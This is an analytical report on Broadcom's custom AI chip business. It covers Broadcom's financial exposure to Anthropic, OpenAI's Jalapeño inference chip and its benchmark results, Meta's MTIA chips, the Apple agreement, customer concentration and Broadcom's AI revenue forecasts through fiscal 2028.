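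Suppose Anthropic pays all the rent on the $125.2 billion lease, about $25 billion a year, with notes. The SPV's lenders would still need cash, so Broadcom would have to provide it in exchange for the notes. Anthropic would reach the $42 billion ceiling on notes in early 2029. By then the debt covered by the two guarantees would have fallen to about $48 billion, so Broadcom would have about $90 billion at risk, plus about $3 billion of interest.

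The peak would be lower if a financing partner took some of the notes. It would also stay near $70 billion if the notes could not cover rent on equipment that the October SPV owns, which is quite possible because the contract limits the notes to fees owed to Broadcom.

Broadcom would lose only part of the amount in a default, because the chips would still be worth something. If Anthropic defaulted in early 2029 and used TPUs had lost half their value each year, the guarantees would cost Broadcom about $20 billion. The notes could cost it another $45 billion, less whatever is in the restricted account, because the SPV's lenders would have first claim on the chips. The total loss could reach about $65 billion, or nearly five quarters of free cash flow at the summer's rate.

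These totals leave out Broadcom's Anthropic shares, any unpaid bills, and supplies Broadcom has ordered for undelivered chips. In May, Broadcom had binding commitments to buy $128.1 billion of goods, mostly inventory and nearly all for fiscal 2027 and 2028. If Anthropic accounts for a third of those purchases, in line with its expected share of AI revenue, about $43 billion of the commitments are for Anthropic. Broadcom could redirect some of the supplies to Google, which uses the same chips, but Google would also be the most likely buyer for Anthropic's used TPUs at the same time.

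## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

OpenAI began designing its Jalapeño chip in mid-2024. Tan expects OpenAI to be Broadcom's second-largest XPU customer in 2028 because of Jalapeño and its successor. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), Anthropic relies on a chip that Google designed, and it did not confirm until August 2026 that it was looking to set up its own chip design effort.

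### The 10-gigawatt agreement

On 13 October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators. Under the plan, OpenAI designs the accelerators and the systems around them, while Broadcom helps develop and deploy them and supplies the networking (OpenAI, 2025). The companies aimed to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029, in OpenAI's data centres and those of its partners.

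OpenAI and Broadcom already had agreements to develop and supply the accelerators, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) advised OpenAI on them. The companies had signed only a term sheet for the racks. A term sheet is an outline that companies usually turn into a binding contract later. They published no price or minimum order. OpenAI had therefore committed more clearly to working with Broadcom than to buying 10 gigawatts of hardware.

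OpenAI said the deal included no investment or stock, and Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia and AMD. Broadcom therefore avoided accusations of circular financing at first, but neither company explained how OpenAI, which was unprofitable, would pay.

By the following June, part of the plan had become firmer. On the results call transcribed in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Broadcom Inc Earnings Call*, Tan said Broadcom had "a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027" within the larger agreement. He did not say what either company would owe if it fell short, and he mentioned no similar commitment for the other 8.7 gigawatts.

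### How Jalapeño works

OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for inference, on 24 June. OpenAI still needs other companies' hardware to train its models, and its vice-president of hardware, Richard Ho, told Axios that Nvidia and AMD would both remain suppliers.

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip can process the user's whole request at once, so its speed depends mainly on how much arithmetic it can do. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and memory usually limits its speed, as it does for TPU 8i.

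Jalapeño multiplies numbers in a grid similar to a TPU's, but OpenAI's engineers organised the memory differently. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) explain in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that the engineers divided the processor's cores into groups and gave each group fast access to its own portion of the high-bandwidth memory. The software stores the data each group needs in that group's portion, so most of it travels only a short distance. In a GPU, requests for data pass through a more complicated memory system, which adds delay.

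The chip uses HBM4, a newer generation of memory than current TPUs have. It can read 15.4 terabytes a second from it, about 1.8 times as much as Google's TPU 8i. The version now at the factory should reach 13.4 petaflops with four-bit numbers, compared with 10.1 for the TPU 8i.

The drawback of this design is that the chip must fetch data before a core needs it, and the core has to wait whenever the prediction is poor. Programmers can reduce the waiting by tuning each kernel, but this is slow work. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that OpenAI uses Codex, its AI coding tool, to search for the best way to fetch data for each task. Some kernels are about 3,000 lines long.

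OpenAI based the design on its experience of running ChatGPT, Codex and the API through which other companies use its models. Agents were a particular concern because they work in many steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. An agent that needs 50 steps takes five minutes at six seconds a step, but less than a minute and a half at 1.65 seconds a step.

OpenAI's traffic also influenced its decision to use every Jalapeño for both prefill and decode. Companies that run large models on GPUs often reserve separate chips for each stage, since the two strain the hardware differently. But the balance between long requests and long answers shifts during the day, and chips in one group can sit idle while users wait for the other. Using every chip for both stages gives up some efficiency when demand is steady, but makes it easier to cope when demand changes.

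Shan and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis call Jalapeño a general inference chip and reject press reports that it suits only OpenAI's models.

### Broadcom's part of the system

Broadcom turned OpenAI's design into a chip that TSMC could make, and Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks. OpenAI says the team took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, starting from when OpenAI began hiring the team. OpenAI used its own models to speed up the work, and told Shan and colleagues that AI had reduced the area of the chip's matrix units by 10%.

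Jalapeño brings Broadcom more networking revenue than a TPU might, because Google uses its own networking. Each rack holds 128 accelerators, and each accelerator can send 4.8 terabits a second to the others in its rack. Together they need 614 terabits a second, exactly the capacity of the rack's six Tomahawk 6 switches. A second network connects up to 16 racks, or 2,048 accelerators. Shan and colleagues think it uses four more Tomahawk 6 chips per rack, for a total of ten.

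Shan and colleagues estimate that the networking that joins the accelerators, including these switches, makes up only about 10% of the whole system's cost.

### The August test results

OpenAI published its first detailed results on 25 August, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It tested three models whose weights anyone can download: its own GPT-OSS 120B, and DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 from Chinese companies. It compared the chip with Nvidia's GB200 and the later GB300, both from the Grace Blackwell generation. The test came from InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs, and used requests of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

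The last column of the table is calculated from OpenAI's figures and the power ratings it used.

| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's peak throughput per kilowatt | Shortest time for a full answer, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Jalapeño's peak throughput per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times Nvidia's | 1.03 s and 1.80 s | 1.1 times Nvidia's |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 s and 5.99 s | 0.8 times |
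| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 s and 5.31 s | 0.8 times |

Throughput is the number of tokens a system handles each second across all its users. A chip reaches its highest throughput by serving many users at once, which makes each of them wait longer.

Jalapeño's advantage at peak throughput comes from its low power use. OpenAI divided each chip's throughput by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for GB300. On the two larger models, one GB300 handles more tokens than one Jalapeño but uses twice the power. OpenAI has good reason to care more about power than about the number of chips, because it is short of electricity for its data centres. Shan and colleagues also compared the systems by total data-centre electricity use, including servers and cooling, and Jalapeño still beat Blackwell in almost every setting.

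The most dramatic figure in OpenAI's results is a 104-fold advantage over Nvidia's GB300 on DeepSeek R1. It applies only at GB300's fastest single-user speed, 169 tokens a second, where the Nvidia system has almost no capacity left for other users. It is fairer to say that Jalapeño could match that speed while delivering about 62% of its peak throughput, which is a strength for a service that wants to answer many people quickly.

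Shan and colleagues watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the chip's answers to a set of maths problems were about as accurate as those from Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI supplied the numbers, and Shan's team did not run the full benchmark or see results from its newer test, AgentX, which uses long conversations with many turns. These put more strain on the software that stores and reuses earlier text, so Jalapeño might do less well on them. The missing AgentX results are a significant gap because OpenAI designed the chip with agents in mind.

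OpenAI published no prices or comparison with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin. It said Jalapeño's lead was wider on OpenAI's own frontier models but released no figures for them.

### Testing Tan's comparisons with Nvidia

Eight days later, on the September results call, Tan said that Jalapeño outperforms Grace Blackwell in performance per watt, latency, throughput and power. OpenAI's inference results support him, at least for the three models it tested, except on throughput. Jalapeño's lead over GB300 disappears when throughput is measured per chip.

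Tan then compared Jalapeño with a newer GPU on OpenAI's workloads. StatementDog transcribes his words as "very robust GPUs", almost certainly a mishearing of "Vera Rubin GPUs". Outsiders can't check his comparison on OpenAI's own models, but public models provide some evidence. Shan and colleagues compared the August results with figures that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave had published for Vera Rubin in July. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt.

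Jalapeño achieved its results without speculative decoding, in which a system guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. Vera Rubin's results included it. However, both chips were at an early stage, and Nvidia's engineers will keep improving their software. Jalapeño's performance in August therefore seems comparable to Vera Rubin's, but Vera Rubin had a practical advantage because Nvidia was already shipping it to customers.

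Tan's claim about cost has less support. He said a customer can do all this "at half the cost of a GPU", without saying whether he meant the purchase price or the cost of each answer. His wording suggests the cost of doing the same work, but the only evidence he accepted on the call, Rasgon's comparison of revenue per gigawatt, concerned purchase price.

The cost of each answer also depends on how much work the hardware does and what it costs to run. Shan and colleagues used the total cost of owning each system to estimate that Jalapeño and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, produce almost the same number of output tokens per dollar. On that estimate, Jalapeño does not halve the cost of output compared with Vera Rubin. It may do so compared with Grace Blackwell, but OpenAI has not published the prices needed to check.

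Their estimate also casts some doubt on the purchase price. If Jalapeño produces more tokens per megawatt but the same number per dollar, a megawatt of Jalapeño must cost at least as much to own and run as a megawatt of Vera Rubin. That would be surprising if the hardware were half the price. However, the two results may apply to different response speeds, which would weaken this conclusion.

Speculative decoding could still prove Tan right. Shan and colleagues say it typically cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. If it only halved OpenAI's cost per token on Jalapeño, and Vera Rubin's stayed the same, Jalapeño would produce tokens at half Vera Rubin's cost.

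### From samples to gigawatts

Tan said that Broadcom shipped Jalapeño in the quarter that ended in early August. The chips were probably samples, since he used "production shipments" for TPU 8i but not for Jalapeño, and in June he had said that production would begin in late 2026. At the end of August, Shan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would have only engineering samples for some time.

| Period | Plan for OpenAI | Status |
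|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | First shipments | Done, probably samples |
| End of 2026 | First use in data centres | OpenAI's target |
| 2027 | 1.3 GW | Contractual commitment |
| 2028 | More than 5 GW | Tan's forecast |
| 2029 | Up to about 3.7 GW | Remainder of the original 10 GW |

Broadcom and OpenAI plan to have about 13% of the 10 gigawatts in place by the end of 2027. They could still meet the original target, but they would have to install most of the capacity in the final two years.

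Even the 1.3 gigawatts may not all be running by then. A Jalapeño rack and its servers draw about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per accelerator, so 1.3 gigawatts would take roughly a million chips. Shan and colleagues report that production will rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year. Chips that leave the factory in December are unlikely to be in use before 2028. Much of Broadcom's revenue from the 1.3 gigawatts may also come in fiscal 2028.

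OpenAI's next goal is much smaller, at 100 megawatts, or about 80,000 chips. In August it was still testing the chip for production and planned to collect reliability data with data-centre partners until January. Shan and colleagues expect the main difficulties to be producing enough hardware and running it reliably, since the software already works well.

The forecast for 2028 depends partly on a second chip. Tan said in September that this chip was approaching tape-out and that the companies were also developing a third. Jalapeño reached tape-out in November 2025, about two years before most of its planned output. If the second chip took as long, it would reach high-volume production around the end of 2028. Broadcom would then have to supply most of that year's 5 gigawatts as Jalapeño chips, or increase production of the second chip much faster than that of the first.

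OpenAI has strong reasons to continue with Jalapeño, so a delay would not necessarily mean that it was losing interest. The chip gives it a way to lower its costs and, as TechInsights points out, more bargaining power with Nvidia. But OpenAI is also keeping other options open. Within two months, its team used AI to write kernels that got three models working well on Jalapeño, none of which it had originally planned to run there. The same tools should make it easier for OpenAI to move work to a competitor's chip if Broadcom is late.

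### Who will pay for the chips

In May 2026, Gardizy reported in The Information's *OpenAI’s AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag* that OpenAI and Broadcom had not settled how to fund even the first phase of their deal. According to Stocktwits' *AVGO Stock Drops After Financing Deal With OpenAI For Custom Chips*, this phase covered 1.3 gigawatts, and OpenAI was negotiating for Broadcom to finance it.

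Broadcom would do so only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of the chips, worth around $7 billion. Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag* explains that Microsoft would install them in its data centres and rent them back to OpenAI. Broadcom could then rely on one of the world's most creditworthy companies for part of the money. Kawa's *OpenAI’s massive custom chip deal with Broadcom is reportedly facing financing difficulties* says Broadcom would also accept other buyers if OpenAI could find them.

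The condition suggests that Broadcom was unwilling to take the whole risk on OpenAI, seven months after announcing the 10-gigawatt plan. The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent* reports that Sachin Katti, a manager at OpenAI, called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" in an internal message and noted that it would apply only to the first chip.

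Microsoft had not agreed at that point, and it designs its own AI chips. On the September call, Vivek Arya asked how far AI labs can choose their chips when cloud companies and investors provide the buildings and the money. Tan conceded that the labs rely on other companies' data centres for now, but he expects them to run their own. In June he had named Microsoft as a partner for deploying Jalapeño, without saying whether it would buy any chips.

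On 8 October, 金融界's *AI基建融资潮再添一例！博通((AVGO.US)为OpenAI芯片项目筹划逾500亿美元融资* (2026) relayed reports that Broadcom was arranging more than $50 billion in financing for OpenAI's chips, and that Apollo and Blackstone, the investors behind Anthropic's leases, were in talks to take part. No deal appears to have closed by early December.

The figure may have risen from $18 billion to $50 billion because the earlier one covers only what Broadcom supplies and the later one covers complete systems, rather than because OpenAI is buying more chips. At the price per gigawatt of Anthropic's June lease, $50 billion would pay for about 1.4 gigawatts of equipment, close to the amount in OpenAI's contract. Peddie, in *OpenAI’s $180B chip bet hits a wall*, puts the cost of the whole project at up to $180 billion by 2029, and even that would be too low if each gigawatt cost as much as Anthropic's.

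Investors may want the kind of guarantee that Broadcom gave for Anthropic. A guarantee covering the same share of the financing as in those two deals would add $35 billion to $43 billion to Broadcom's exposure. Backing two labs spreads the risk a little, because one could fail by losing customers to the other, but it would not help much if a fall in demand for AI hurt both.

Jalapeño is also weaker security for a loan than a TPU, because only OpenAI uses it. The August tests suggest that another AI company could run its models on the chip, but it would need OpenAI's programming tools and engineers who knew how to use them. If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft might be the most likely buyer, since it already works with OpenAI and has the data centres. But Microsoft could push for a low price, knowing that Broadcom had few other buyers.

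## Meta, Apple and the unnamed customers

On the September call transcribed by StatementDog, Tan said that four of Broadcom's six XPU customers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, were financially secure enough to pay for their own chips. The four are Google, Meta and two companies he has not named. Apple signed a custom-chip agreement with Broadcom in July, but it may not be an XPU customer.

### What Meta's chips do

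Meta calls its accelerators MTIA, for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. By March, it had installed hundreds of thousands of them to help choose the posts and ads people see in its apps (Meta, 2026).

When someone opens Instagram, a recommendation model scores many posts and shows the highest-scoring ones. For each score, it looks up lists of numbers that represent the user and the post, then combines them. Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) explain in *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* that these lookups are small and scattered across memory. Memory bandwidth therefore matters less than it does for a language model. Billions of people use Meta's apps every day, which gives Meta enough of this one kind of work to justify designing a chip for it.

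Meta now wants MTIA to run language models too. The table follows the company's own roadmap, Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026).

| Chip | Main use | Memory bandwidth | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | Starting point | In production |
| MTIA 400 | Generative AI and recommendations | 51% more than MTIA 300 | Lab tests finished |
| MTIA 450 | Generative AI inference | Twice MTIA 400 | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 |
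| MTIA 500 | Generative AI inference | 50% more than MTIA 450 | Mass deployment planned for 2027 |

Meta advertises a 25-fold increase in computing speed from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500. Part of that comes from measuring the 300 with eight-bit numbers and the 500 with four-bit ones. The 4.5-fold increase in memory bandwidth is a better guide to how much faster the chips will generate text.

Meta plans to release a chip about every six months, whereas most companies take a year or more. Its engineers build each accelerator from chiplets, separate pieces of silicon that they can replace one at a time. The last three chips also fit the same racks and network. Frequent releases reduce the risk that AI models will have changed by the time a chip is ready, but they leave Meta and Broadcom little time to recover if a chip runs late.

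### Three generations and 3 gigawatts

Meta (2026) announced an expanded agreement with Broadcom in April, a week after the Google and Anthropic filing. Meta committed to more than 1 gigawatt as the first phase of a larger rollout. The agreement runs through 2029, according to The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026). Tan also gave up his seat on Meta's board, and with it his vote, but he became an adviser on the custom chip roadmap that Broadcom is paid to build.

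In September, Tan said Broadcom would deliver three generations of MTIA by the end of 2027 and that he had "line of sight" to 3 gigawatts through 2028. These are probably MTIA 400, 450 and 500, since SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Meta was already using MTIA 300 in March. At Rasgon's figure of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, 3 gigawatts would bring Broadcom $33 billion to $36 billion.

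Only the first gigawatt is known to have been ordered. On the June call transcribed by AllMind, Tan said Broadcom had received that order and would start delivering the accelerators and networking in the second half of 2027, so much of the revenue will probably fall in fiscal 2028.

Yet Broadcom also expected to begin production shipments of an MTIA chip in the quarter that ended on 1 November 2026. Those shipments presumably belong to an earlier order, unless the companies have brought the first gigawatt forward. The chip is probably the one Meta calls Iris. According to an internal memo described in *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026), Meta tested Iris in six weeks and found no major problems. Iris is one of the four chips in the March roadmap and, by elimination, is MTIA 400.

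The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) reported in September that Meta was testing MTIA 450, code-named Arke, and planned to deploy MTIA 500, or Astrid, by the end of 2027. Both dates fit the March roadmap, though any further delay would put Astrid behind schedule. The article calls Arke a training chip, but Meta's engineers designed it mainly for inference.

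It is less certain that Broadcom is working on all three. Sohail of the technology site Wccftech relayed a DigiTimes story that Meta had given Arke to MediaTek. Meta has not confirmed this, and in March it credited the whole MTIA family to its partnership with Broadcom. Tan's count is also evidence against the story, because without Arke it is hard to find three new generations due by the end of 2027.

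### Cancelled chips and other suppliers

Paul and colleagues at Reuters wrote that MTIA had floundered since Meta launched it more than five years earlier. The latest setback came in February, when Meta scrapped Olympus, a more advanced chip for training, according to Tech Brew (2026), which cited The Information. Ma and colleagues at SemiAnalysis blame an overambitious design and software that was far from ready.

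The cancellation of Olympus probably helped Broadcom in the short term. Olympus was to use technology from Rivos, a chip start-up that Meta bought in 2025 for more than $2.5 billion. Meta is instead keeping its existing architecture through a future MTIA 600. It has also started Phoebe, another chip based on Rivos technology, which it plans to send to the factory in 2028. Large-scale production of Phoebe would then be unlikely before 2029, the last year of the Broadcom agreement.

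Meta also gained engineers from Rivos who can manage a chip's manufacturing and testing without Broadcom. Ma and colleagues estimate that a company could build such a team from scratch for perhaps $100 million a year or more. That is about 1% of what Broadcom would receive for a single gigawatt, so even a small saving on each chip would cover the cost. Doing the work well enough to avoid delays is harder than paying for the team. Meta has since laid off about 30% of the Rivos engineers, and one of the start-up's founders has left, which makes an early break with Broadcom less likely.

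Meta buys many other chips. TechSpot lists multi-gigawatt deals for GPUs from AMD and Nvidia and a custom-chip partnership with Arm, and Tech Brew reports a multibillion-dollar deal for Google's TPUs. Broadcom may also profit from the TPU deal, since it makes some of those chips for Google.

According to the memo, Meta planned to increase its computing capacity from 7 gigawatts in 2026 to 14 gigawatts in 2027. Broadcom's 3 gigawatts would equal about a fifth of the 2027 total, and Meta has until the end of 2028 to install them. MTIA's share could grow, because Meta compares the total cost of each supplier's hardware for each kind of work. MTIA could also lose some of the 2 gigawatts that Meta has not yet ordered.

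### Can Meta pay for its chips?

Meta has more than enough revenue to pay Broadcom, but less spare cash than Tan's description suggests. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier, but its costs rose 68% and its operating profit fell 37% to $13.0 billion.

*Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the lower profit to an $18 billion settlement with nearly all US states. If Meta charged the whole amount to that quarter, the settlement explains most of the $20.9 billion rise in costs. But *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that capital spending nearly doubled and put pressure on free cash flow. Meta now plans to raise cash by issuing a new class of non-voting shares, and it has already used outside lenders for its Hyperion data centre.

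Meta expected to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The 3 gigawatts would cost it about a quarter of that, spread over two years or more, so Broadcom has little reason to fear that Meta will fail to pay. A greater danger is that Meta will spend less or change its mind about a chip. Ma and colleagues report that some suppliers already give priority to Amazon or Google because Meta cancels designs so often.

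### The Apple agreement

On 6 July 2026 Broadcom announced new long-term agreements with Apple in another one-sentence notice. Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) covers "a range of custom ASIC silicon products" for several generations of Apple products through 2031. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is any chip designed for a particular job. The term includes both XPUs and wireless chips made for phones.

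Broadcom mentioned neither AI accelerators nor wireless parts, so the agreements could cover either or both. It also disclosed no price or quantity. Wireless parts seem more likely to be the main component, because Broadcom has long supplied them for iPhones and said the chips were for use in Apple's products, a description that fits an accelerator for Apple's own data centres less well. The agreements could still include an accelerator, since The Information reported in December 2024 that Apple was developing an AI server chip with Broadcom.

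The July agreements did not add to Broadcom's count of XPU customers, which was six in both June and September. Apple could already have been one of the two unnamed companies. But in September Tan described the six as developers of leading AI models, and Apple is better known for buying other companies' AI technology, so it is safer to leave Apple out of the AI forecast. Wireless chip revenue would count towards Broadcom's non-AI semiconductor sales, which were $4.2 billion in the summer quarter.

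### From three customers to six

In September 2025 Broadcom had three XPU customers and four prospects, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom’s stock falls despite another crushing earnings and revenue beat* (2025). By December it had five customers, having added Anthropic and an unnamed company with a $1 billion order. SiliconANGLE guessed that OpenAI was among the five, but Tan presented OpenAI as a sixth customer in March 2026.

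Broadcom appears to count a company as a customer once it has committed to buying chips in quantity. Anthropic and the unnamed company both joined the list after placing large orders. OpenAI announced its partnership with Broadcom in October 2025, but Tan left it off the list two months later, so working together on a design was evidently not enough. A customer also does not need its own design, since Anthropic buys chips that use Google's.

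| Customer | Chip | What Broadcom has said about volume | Who pays, according to Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Google |
| Anthropic | Google's TPU | 5 GW in 2027, 10 GW more in 2028 | Anthropic, with outside finance |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño and its successor | 1.3 GW in 2027, over 5 GW in 2028 | OpenAI, with outside finance |
| Meta | MTIA | 3 GW through 2028 | Meta |
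| Two unnamed companies | Not disclosed | $6 billion of orders by June 2026 | The companies themselves |

Meta was almost certainly one of the original three customers, along with Google, because Broadcom had worked on Meta's chips for years. If so, one of the two unnamed companies is the third original customer and the other is the one that ordered $1 billion of chips. Reuters reported in June 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was developing an AI chip with Broadcom. ByteDance could be the third original customer, but Tan has not named it.

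Tan said in June that shipments to the two companies would begin in late 2026 and accelerate in 2027. Their $6 billion in orders probably includes the original $1 billion. At Rasgon's rate, $6 billion would pay for about half a gigawatt, far less than any of the named customers plans to install. In his prepared remarks in September, Tan described the other four customers' plans but gave no new figures for these two.

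### How much depends on a few buyers

Tan told Rasgon that four of the six customers were "just simply going to be huge". He almost certainly meant Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the four he had named that day. Of those four, only Google and Meta are, by his account, able to pay without Broadcom's help.

Rasgon counted about 30 gigawatts that the six customers plan to deploy in 2027 and 2028, and Tan accepted the figure as a measure of demand. Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 21 gigawatts, and the four customers that finance themselves account for roughly 9, or 30%. Broadcom would lose about a tenth of the total if Meta dropped its entire plan, and a third if Anthropic dropped only its plan for 2028.

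Broadcom's five largest end customers accounted for about 40% of its revenue in its last annual report, and their share has probably grown since. In the summer quarter of 2026, XPUs alone brought in about 41% of the company's revenue. Most of that must have come from Google and Anthropic, because OpenAI was probably receiving only samples, the two unnamed companies were still waiting for their first shipments, and Meta's next chip had not reached production.

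If Broadcom's software and non-AI chips keep selling at the rate it forecast for autumn 2026, they will bring in about $52 billion in fiscal 2027. Adding $115 billion from AI would bring total revenue to about $167 billion. Anthropic is likely to provide between a third and a half of the AI revenue, which would be roughly 23% to 34% of Broadcom's total revenue.

Broadcom's profit is somewhat less concentrated than its revenue. Software, which Broadcom sells to a separate group of business customers, made up 30% of revenue in the summer quarter but about 37% of operating profit. That income would help Broadcom absorb the loss of a large XPU customer, though it would not replace the growth Tan has forecast.

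## The revenue forecast: from $100 billion to $230 billion a year

Tan gave investors a revenue forecast for 2027 on the March 2026 results call and repeated it in June. In September he raised it and added a forecast for 2028.

| Results call | Forecast for 2027 | Forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | More than $100 billion | None |
| June 2026 | More than $100 billion, for the fiscal year | Further growth, with no figure |
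| September 2026 | About $115 billion, for the fiscal year | $230 billion, for the fiscal year |

### What Tan promised in March

Tan told analysts that Broadcom had a line of sight to "AI revenue from chips, just chips, in excess of $100 billion in 2027", according to CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success*. He said the company had secured the supply it needed. His wording left some doubt about which products he was counting and which year he meant.

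"Just chips" almost certainly included networking chips as well as accelerators. In the June transcript from AllMind, Tan called the same $100 billion his guidance for AI semiconductor revenue, which includes networking, and said it was pretty much what he had indicated a quarter earlier. If the earlier $100 billion had covered only accelerators, it would have implied about $137 billion of AI revenue, based on accelerators' 73% share in the summer quarter. The June figure would then have been a cut of more than a quarter, and nobody on the call treated it as a cut.

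Tan was more likely excluding software, and perhaps also the complete racks that Broadcom was then selling to Anthropic. If he excluded the racks in March, including them later could explain part of the increase to $115 billion.

Tan also said only "2027" in March, then tied the forecast to fiscal 2027 in June. Broadcom's fiscal year ends about two months before the calendar year, and its sales are growing quickly. If it meets its current forecasts and grows at a steady rate within each year, it will sell roughly $11 billion more in calendar 2027 than in fiscal 2027. If Tan originally meant the calendar year, he raised the target by about a tenth in June without changing the number.

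Broadcom expected $10.7 billion of AI revenue in the spring quarter, which the stock-research site MarketBeat converted to an annual rate of $42.8 billion. By either calendar, sales would have to more than double from that rate to meet the forecast. MarketBeat still thought the forecast might be conservative, because Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein had tried on the March call to work out a more precise number from customers' capacity in gigawatts.

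### What the April agreements added

The agreements with Google and Anthropic came a month after the forecast. They probably gave Broadcom contracts for sales that Tan had already counted in the $100 billion. In March he had described Anthropic's demand for 2027 as more than 3 gigawatts, close to the 3.5 gigawatts in the April filing.

At Rasgon's later estimate of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, 3.5 gigawatts are worth about $40 billion to Broadcom. If that had been new business for 2027, Tan would have had reason in June to raise his forecast to about $140 billion. He kept it at more than $100 billion, although he said Broadcom was on track "if not stronger". Meta's agreement, also signed in April, didn't change the forecast either.

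The contracts made the forecast more credible and helped Tan look further ahead. According to the summary in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, management's visibility now extended into 2028. Broadcom took more than $30 billion in AI orders in the spring quarter, nearly three times its AI revenue for the quarter.

Harlan Sur of JPMorgan asked in June whether the backlog for the second half of fiscal 2026 and all of fiscal 2027 had reached $200 billion. Tan wouldn't confirm it and repeated his figure of more than $100 billion for 2027. Even Broadcom's September guidance adds up to only about $153 billion for those six quarters. If Sur's number were right and Broadcom delivered all of it on time, fiscal 2027 revenue would be about $162 billion.

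### Results so far

Broadcom has met or slightly exceeded its short-term AI guidance in every reported quarter of fiscal 2026. The table combines its quarterly announcements with Tan's remarks on the earnings calls. The last row shows guidance because Broadcom doesn't report that quarter's results until 9 December.

| Quarter of fiscal 2026 | Guidance for AI revenue | AI revenue | Growth from previous quarter | Share of company revenue |
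|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, to 1 February | $8.2 billion | $8.4 billion | 29% | 43% |
| Second, to 3 May | $10.7 billion | $10.8 billion | 29% | 49% |
| Third, to 2 August | $16.0 billion | $16.7 billion | 54% | 56% |
| Fourth, to 1 November | $21.7 billion | Not yet reported | 30% | 62% |

The four quarters add up to $57.6 billion, which Broadcom rounds to $58 billion. In June Tan had forecast $56 billion for the year, but he had also said that second-half revenue would be double first-half revenue. The second forecast is closer to the current figures. Broadcom's revenue was $19.2 billion in the first half, and the company now expects $38.4 billion in the second.

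Accelerators produced nearly all of the summer quarter's AI revenue growth. Tan put networking at almost 40% of AI revenue in the spring quarter, or a little over $4 billion, according to AllMind's transcript. In the summer quarter, networking revenue rose to about $4.5 billion, while accelerator revenue rose from about $6.6 billion to $12.2 billion.

Tan expects networking to grow as fast as accelerators over the next few years. If networking stays at 27% of AI revenue, its share in the summer, Broadcom will need to sell about $31 billion of networking products in fiscal 2027 and $62 billion in fiscal 2028, which is more than its entire AI revenue in fiscal 2026.

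### The growth Broadcom still needs

Broadcom's latest guidance is $21.7 billion for the autumn quarter. Four quarters at that rate would bring in about $87 billion. To reach $115 billion in fiscal 2027, Broadcom has to average nearly $29 billion a quarter, about a third more.

That doesn't require especially fast growth by recent standards. If revenue rises by the same percentage every quarter, growth of just under 12% a quarter is enough. Broadcom has been growing by about 30% or more. The path would look roughly like this:

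| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 | $24 billion | $27 billion | $30 billion | $34 billion | $115 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $41 billion | $51 billion | $62 billion | $76 billion | $230 billion |

The fiscal 2028 forecast is harder to reach because growth would have to speed up again, to about 23% a quarter. By the end of that year, Broadcom would be selling AI products at a rate of about $300 billion a year and adding more AI revenue from one quarter to the next than it earned in the first quarter of fiscal 2026.

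Broadcom's forecast has growth slowing in 2027 and speeding up in 2028, which fits Tan's explanation that supply is limiting sales in the first year. If sales grew at a steady rate over all eight quarters, Broadcom would reach the same two-year total with about $125 billion in fiscal 2027 and $220 billion in fiscal 2028. The forecast puts about $10 billion less in the first year. Tan said in September that demand for fiscal 2027 exceeded the forecast, and that he would raise the forecast if Broadcom could get more supply.

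The forecasts also double almost exactly at each step, from $58 billion to $115 billion to $230 billion. Tan described the 2028 figure as a careful estimate based on customers' building sites and the supply of wafers, substrates and memory. Thuener described both figures as showing the "trajectory" of growth. Her description seems to fit the 2028 figure better, because much of the capacity planned for that year is not yet covered by a known contract.

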